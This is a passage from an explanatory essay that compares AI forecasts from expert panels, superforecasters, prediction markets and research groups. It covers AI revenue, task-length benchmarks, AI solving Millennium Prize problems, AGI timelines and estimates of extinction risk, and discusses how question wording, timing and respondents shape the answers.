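Forecasts of AI companies' revenue and of public opinion were less accurate. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling a current figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated, however, how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

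Survey respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their answers have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the score for answering 50% each time. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so respondents had to predict its judgement as well as its technology.

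Expert panels' forecasts have also been too slow over periods of months. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts every month and puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about the length of software task that an AI completes with 80% success, as measured by the research group METR. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert.

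The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest such task took 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the increase was already more than four-fifths of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

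The question is about the longest task any model manages in 2026, so later results can raise the figure but not lower it. The experts' median will be exactly right only if the record rises by another 18 minutes by the end of December. Superforecasters were the more cautious group in 2022, but this time they expected slightly faster progress than the experts. They predicted that AI would reach eight-hour tasks in 2028, while the experts predicted 2030.

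### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven math problems. Until September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. OpenAI then announced that its AI agents had solved a second, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that they proved the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points.

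On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns a function closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

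Few forecasters had expected either result so soon. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus (2021) for a disproof of the Navier–Stokes conjecture was 2081, though only 12 people had answered. A month later, the site's median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, based on 21 forecasters. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had still made any progress on the hypothesis itself.

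Several sites had asked specifically about AI:

| Forecast and date | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Manifold, July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | 31% |
| Manifold, second market, July 2025 | AI solves one in 2025–2029 | 55% |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one, or substantially helps, by 2027 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | The same by 2030 | 20% |
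| Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves the next one, whenever that is | 38% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one alone, in a peer-reviewed journal, before 2030 | 26.5% |

The LEAP figures come from *Wave 2* (2025). The first Manifold figure comes from *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which had 173 traders, and the second comes from *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, which had 46. The Metaculus questions are isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), with 230 forecasters, and Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), with 17.

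These percentages can't be used to rank the methods because the deadlines differ, but a rough conversion makes them easier to compare. If the yearly chance of a solution stayed constant until one was found, Manifold's 31% chance before 2030 implied about 12% by the end of 2026, and the second market's 55% implied 23%. LEAP's experts gave 10% by 2027. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve the next problem by the start of October 2028.

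A solution by AI in 2026 looked unlikely on every site. The two Manifold markets differed from each other much more than the first differed from the expert panel. A third Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had the same title as the second except for two capital letters, and gave 31% to 2025–2029.

The median LEAP expert's forecasts were close to the historical rate through 2030. One solution in 25 years implies about a 9% chance of another by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians were 10%, 20% and 60%, so they seem to have expected AI to make little difference before the 2030s.

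The experts disagreed widely, however. The middle half gave between 3% and 20% for 2027, and the highest tenth gave about 45% or more. Many of those with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by DeepMind's chief executive, who expected to solve one of the Millennium problems within a year or a year and a half. Experts later identified it as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and only a few months off on the date, although OpenAI solved it first. Those with low forecasts argued that Millennium problems need new ideas, unlike Olympiad problems, which can be solved with known techniques. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

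Low forecasts did well on questions with earlier deadlines. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* stood at 0.8% for a solution before July. Manifold's nearly identical question, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, stood at 8% and resolved No on 1 July. The Metaculus forecast scored better, but a single No can't show that 8% was wrong. The Manifold price may still have been too high, because traders usually earn little by betting against long shots.

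A forecast can also score very well for reasons largely unrelated to AI's abilities. In April 2026, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was at 3%. One trader put the chance below one in 100,000 for that year and below one in 1,000 over five years. Under the market's rules, the answer is No because someone outside OpenAI published a valid proof first. The trader's forecast will score almost perfectly, even though an AI helped to prove the hypothesis seven months later.

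### Markets on the prize money

The real-money prediction markets were on when the Clay Institute would next award a Millennium Prize, not on AI. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists a Kalshi contract that pays only if the institute officially announces an award. In June 2026, the listed odds of an award were 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 38% before 2030.

The 13% was almost certainly too high. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. An award before 2028 would have needed a solution published before 2026, and no accepted solution existed. Octagon AI (2026) recorded the same contract in late February with Yes at 16 cents and No at 86. Someone who bought No at that price would have earned about 8.5% a year on a nearly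 certain result. Only about 5,500 contracts had traded, so perhaps nobody who knew the rule thought the profit was worth the effort.

Because of the same rule, two solved problems have produced no early payout. Even if the two years for the Riemann proof began on the day Alpöge released it, the institute couldn't consider it until 20 November 2028. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI supplied a proof that the equations break down, which is allowed under the institute's official statement of the problem. But Kalshi's contract requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof", and a trader could argue that this excludes OpenAI's result. OpenAI has also said it won't seek the prize, according to Daily Baltic.

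Polymarket's contract for 2025 had slightly broader rules. Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* shows that it would also have paid if the institute had merely announced that a problem had been solved. The contract's 228 traders exchanged about $50,000. On 11 September 2026, the institute described Navier–Stokes as "apparently" settled. If the contract had run for another year, traders would probably have disputed whether that wording counted as an announcement of a solution.

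Play-money markets can have the same problem. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders and gave 20% to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to one by AI and 75% to no proof. Its rules require publication in a prestigious journal, so the market could resolve to "No proof" even if someone had found a proof, because the journal was slow to publish it.

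Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* was better worded for someone tracking what AI can do. It requires only that an AI find a proof, somebody post it and most mathematicians accept it. The Riemann hypothesis is on its list. The chance of a proof before 2027 was 29% in April 2026 and 21% on Manifold in June. Most of the fall came from having less time left before the deadline. Whoever resolves the question must still decide whether Claude "found" a proof that it produced with Alpöge.

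### How little a few results can show

This evidence is too limited to conclude that experts beat superforecasters on AI, or that Manifold beat LEAP. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of several events a 10% chance, while a rival gives each of them 30%. On a single question, the rival gets the better Brier score if the event happens, which is 10% of the time. On ten independent questions, the rival scores better only if three or more of the events happen, which has a 7% chance. On fifty, the rival's chance of scoring better is about 1%.

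AI questions are rarely independent, though. If all fifty events depended on whether one new training method worked, they would happen together or not at all. The rival would still win 10% of the time, and fifty questions would reveal no more than one. Real questions fall somewhere in between. When outcomes have an average correlation of r, n questions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r were 0.2 across the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, they would be worth fewer than five.

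The experts gave the four AI results from that tournament 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But better language models help with mathematics, exams and reading all at once. If a single surprise about the pace of AI caused all four results, the evidence favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1. The climate questions are a partial check because they depend on something other than the pace of AI, and the experts did worse on them.

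Dramatic events also distort the comparison. People look up old forecasts after AI wins a gold medal or proves a famous conjecture, and on those questions whoever gave the highest probability scores best. Someone who gives 60% to every breakthrough will look far-sighted each time one happens. The No resolution in July 2025, when a forecast of 0.8% did better than one of 8%, attracted much less attention, but a fair score has to count it too.

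A better test would put the same questions, in the same words, to traders, an expert panel and a forecasting platform on the same day. Some questions should depend on courts, customers or factories instead of on the next model, and some should be ones where AI progress could easily fall short of expectations. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider about 350 resolved forecasts necessary, which is nine times as many as the 2022 tournament has produced so far across all its subjects.

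## AGI dates and AI danger: markets, surveys and tournaments compared

In mid-2026, the median forecaster on Metaculus expected general AI in November 2030. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2050. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions, who answered them and when. Past accuracy doesn't settle which date deserves more trust.

### The open forecasts

A 2023 survey led by Katja Grace collected answers from thousands of people who had published AI papers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares the survey's results with other forecasts, including those from the 2022 tournament. Manifold's *AGI When?* is a play-money market on the year in which an AI will first pass a demanding Turing test. The newest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". *Q3.5 Timelines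 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains how the group reached that forecast.

| Collected | Who answered | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI meets Metaculus' definition of general AI | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI outperforms people at every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
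| By May 2026 | Manifold traders | AI passes an adversarial Turing test | 2046 (average) |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | AI outperforms most professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Mid-2026 | Metaculus forecasters | AI meets the "weakly general" definition | September 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | Metaculus forecasters | AI meets the "general" definition | November 2030 |
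| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI can replace a company's human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The last column mixes several kinds of number. LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel. On that condition, experts gave a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. This is the fairer figure to compare with Metaculus' 2030, because Metaculus' question stays open until 2199.

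Manifold displays an average year, which a few very late dates can pull far beyond the median. A forecast with a 60% chance of 2030 and a 40% chance of 2070 would have a median of 2030 and an average of 2046.

### What has to exist

Under LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile employee on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AI that met this standard in every such occupation except psychotherapy wouldn't count. LEAP also asks its panellists to forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be years after a company builds one. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority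 of non-physical work tasks.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", is narrower. It is reached once an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. One company could reach it in private while AI still did badly in many other occupations, so a date of 2027 for this milestone doesn't contradict a date of 2050 for LEAP's.

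However, Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. LEAP's definition of AGI is similar, but adds conditions on price, commercial release and the panel's agreement. LEAP's experts gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039. The difference in definitions can't account for that gap, so the two groups disagree about AI itself.

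Some forecasters don't define AGI at all. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the *State of AI Report 2026* by the investor Nathan Benaich, which ends its nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. To grade this one, he will have to choose a meaning for "AGI" when he already knows which meaning would make him right.

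### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 2047 when asked about every task and 2116 when asked about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so 80,000 Hours finds the 69-year gap hard to explain. Respondents may have imagined people keeping some jobs that AI could do, such as the priesthood. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology.

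Some respondents probably didn't think hard about either question. The median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, and a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Those tasks include AI research, so the chance that AI can do it would have to rise from 10% to at least 50% in four years. Very sudden progress could make that happen, but few people who expected such progress would have been confident in the 10% figure for 2043.

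A question in the first LEAP survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and its wording caused a longer argument. Even in the slow scenario, AI can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

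*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that respondents had no option for less progress than the slow scenario and might therefore treat it as a minimum. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario covered anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Under that rule the options were complete, but respondents could still have taken them as a hint about what was plausible. Testing this would require giving a similar group different scenarios.

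The institute also misreported the answers. It had asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but it presented these predicted vote shares as probabilities, announcing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average of those shares is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, while the most likely share is 10%. She could sensibly give either number as her forecast of the panel's share, and neither matches the 20% chance she assigns to rapid progress.

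By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't fix the data, because some people misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a probability.

The institute chose the indirect wording so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count votes. The mistake affected one question out of 18. LEAP's AGI question from 2026 also relies on the panel's later judgement, but forecasters give the probability that a majority will agree, so the answers are at least probabilities.

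### Who answers

A respondent's profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. LEAP's experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between these groups in the first three surveys, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. LEAP found no clear sign that economists expect slower AI progress than the other groups or that industry staff expect faster progress, though both have that reputation. Superforecasters' median date for AGI was also only three years earlier than the experts'.

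Interest in AI seems to matter more. LEAP's organisers choose their experts, but Metaculus users decide for themselves whether to answer a question about AGI. 80,000 Hours suspects that those who do are unusually interested in AI.

Two groups of superforecasters using Metaculus' definition of general AI gave very different dates. In 2022, those in the tournament gave it a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record that had studied AI much more closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. New evidence explains some of the difference, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts and Samotsvety had given considerably later dates in 2022. The rest could be because studying AI makes people better informed, or because people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to study it.

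Recent results give some support to the better-informed explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd also wrote the 80,000 Hours review, so the two assessments aren't independent.

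### What forecasters stand to gain

80,000 Hours found that AI company leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years. They benefit from predicting early dates, but they also see unreleased models before anyone else. The AI Futures Project also has an interest in predicting early dates, because it argues for a pause in AI development.

Incentives are a poor explanation for the gap between Metaculus and LEAP, because both groups have little to gain from forecasting such a distant event.

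### When they answered

The survey of AI researchers can look more recent than it is, because a journal published the results in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered. Some of their forecasts were already wrong at publication. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, their estimate was 2025, but AI could do it by 2024 at the latest, and possibly before they answered.

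Metaculus' date has moved a long way, although the question's rules have not changed. It was about 2070 in 2020, soon after the forecaster Matthew Barnett wrote the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). The median was October 2033 by mid-October 2025 and June 2033 two weeks later. A copy kept by Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in mid-March 2026, and by the summer the median was November 2030. LEAP's experts gave their answers during those last few months, when the date moved almost two years closer.

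The AI Futures Project's dates changed even faster. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November, everyone in the group thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

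They changed their minds mainly because of one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

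They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending companies' own reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

These dates are close together, but several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on what AI companies report about themselves, so they could share an error. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were only 1.3 times, much of the reason for the new dates would disappear. LEAP's experts made their forecasts in May, about six months before this update, so those forecasts don't show how they would have reacted to METR's estimate.

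### Do narrow rules make dates earlier?

Sarma and colleagues offer a general explanation for why markets and platforms give earlier dates than surveys. Markets and platforms use narrow tests so that their questions can be checked. These tests are easier to pass than a broad definition of AGI, so the forecast dates are probably earlier.

The tournament's superforecasters are good evidence for this because they answered questions with different definitions at about the same time. They gave a 50% chance that AI would meet Metaculus' criteria by 2060, but only a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Depending on which answer they saw, a reader could have concluded that the superforecasters expected AGI this century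 or thought it very unlikely.

Comparisons between different groups often show the opposite, with later dates for narrower tests. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 25% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, while the superforecasters gave the same chance that AI would pass Metaculus' much narrower tests by 2048. In 2020, the Metaculus median was 2070, ten years later than the date researchers gave in 2022 for AI that could do every task. If narrow rules were the main influence on these forecasts, the dates for Metaculus' tests should have been earlier in both cases.

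A specific test can also be harder than a broad one. Metaculus requires an AI that can control a robot, while LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work. 80,000 Hours thinks the robot requirement makes the Metaculus definition too strict. It also considers the definition too lax, because an AI could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or produce original scientific ideas. Each definition requires something the other doesn't, so AI could satisfy either one first.

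The Manifold market has the narrowest target in the table, a single Turing test, and one of the later dates. Its average was 2031 in April 2025 or earlier, 2036 in a later copy of the page, and 2046 after that. The rules stayed the same throughout, so a change in definition didn't cause these shifts. Total trading was 1.1 million mana, to the nearest 100,000, at both 2036 and 2046, so traders moved the average ten years with less than 100,000 mana of trading.

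Narrow rules for what counts as AGI probably do lead to earlier dates when the same people answer in the same year. But who answers and in what year can affect the date more than the rules do, and adding or subtracting a fixed number of years won't convert a survey's date into a market's.

### Estimates of extinction risk

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---:|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% |
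| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Metaculus forecasters, mid-2026 | Humans are extinct five years after AGI | 1% |

The tournament's experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially after months of structured debate. Some of the gap came from different timelines. When the superforecasters assumed that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled, to over 1.5%. The experts' estimate would presumably rise under the same assumption, so the superforecasters' increase alone doesn't show how much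 of the disagreement would remain.

Metaculus gives an even chance of AGI by November 2030 and a 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. Together, these imply about a 0.5% chance that AGI arrives by that date and extinction follows within five years. That is more than the tournament's superforecasters gave for the whole period to 2100. The 1% figure comes from only 168 forecasters, and the scoring rule gives them no reward for a high estimate that proves right.

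Forecasters also disagreed far more than the medians show. For extinction by 2030, the median superforecaster gave one chance in a million, but one superforecaster initially gave 21.9%. If all 80 answered, that forecast alone would put the group's average above 0.27%, more than 2,700 times the median. A dashboard could honestly display either the median or the average, but readers would draw very different conclusions from each.

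Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came before AI was advanced enough. A takeover needn't kill everyone, so their estimate isn't directly comparable with the 0.38% figure. But the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap between two groups of successful forecasters.

The format of an answer can affect an estimate more than who gives it. The same forum post describes a 2023 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author who replied to the post saw this as a problem specific to measuring very low probabilities.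 That makes the result less worrying for AGI dates than for extinction estimates, which can involve such probabilities.

Manifold's play-money odds can't settle the matter, because its extinction markets work more like polls than bets.

### What each method adds

Markets and forecasting platforms update the fastest. Metaculus's AGI date moved in spring 2026, while the 2023 survey still showed 2047. Quick updates help someone who wants to know whether forecasters took a new model seriously. Someone choosing a degree will probably care more about whether the date is roughly right, and daily updates don't help with that.

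Survey organisers can choose whom to ask. Grace's team reached thousands of researchers, including many who would never join a forecasting site. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population. In spring 2026, 42% of them expected AI's effect on the country over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public also expected slower progress in most of LEAP's earlier forecasts, so its pessimism doesn't come from expecting AGI sooner. These differences between groups can't be seen in an exchange price, which combines everyone's bets into one number.

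LEAP also asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters twice, in mid-2025 and in spring 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers to the panel can't have caused these increases, because the same people answered both times.

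Survey respondents and research groups can explain their forecasts. LEAP's first three surveys collected 1.7 million words of explanation. When the AI Futures Project changed its forecast, readers could look up METR's estimate and decide whether it justified the change. Manifold's date moved by ten years without any such explanation.

A tournament can estimate extinction risk, which no market can price properly. The 2022 organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, so they could pay for effort without waiting to see whether extinction happened. The participants who did best by this measure gave the lowest estimates of AI risk, possibly because they judged the danger well, or just because they were good at predicting the answers of cautious colleagues.

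AI forecasters could combine some of these advantages. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while markets cover only a small selection of questions. He reports that specialised AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions by November 2026. Such a system could answer LEAP's AGI question every day, using LEAP's exact definition, and explain each answer. Researchers don't yet know how accurate these systems are on less ordinary questions, and the question of when AGI will arrive is far from ordinary.
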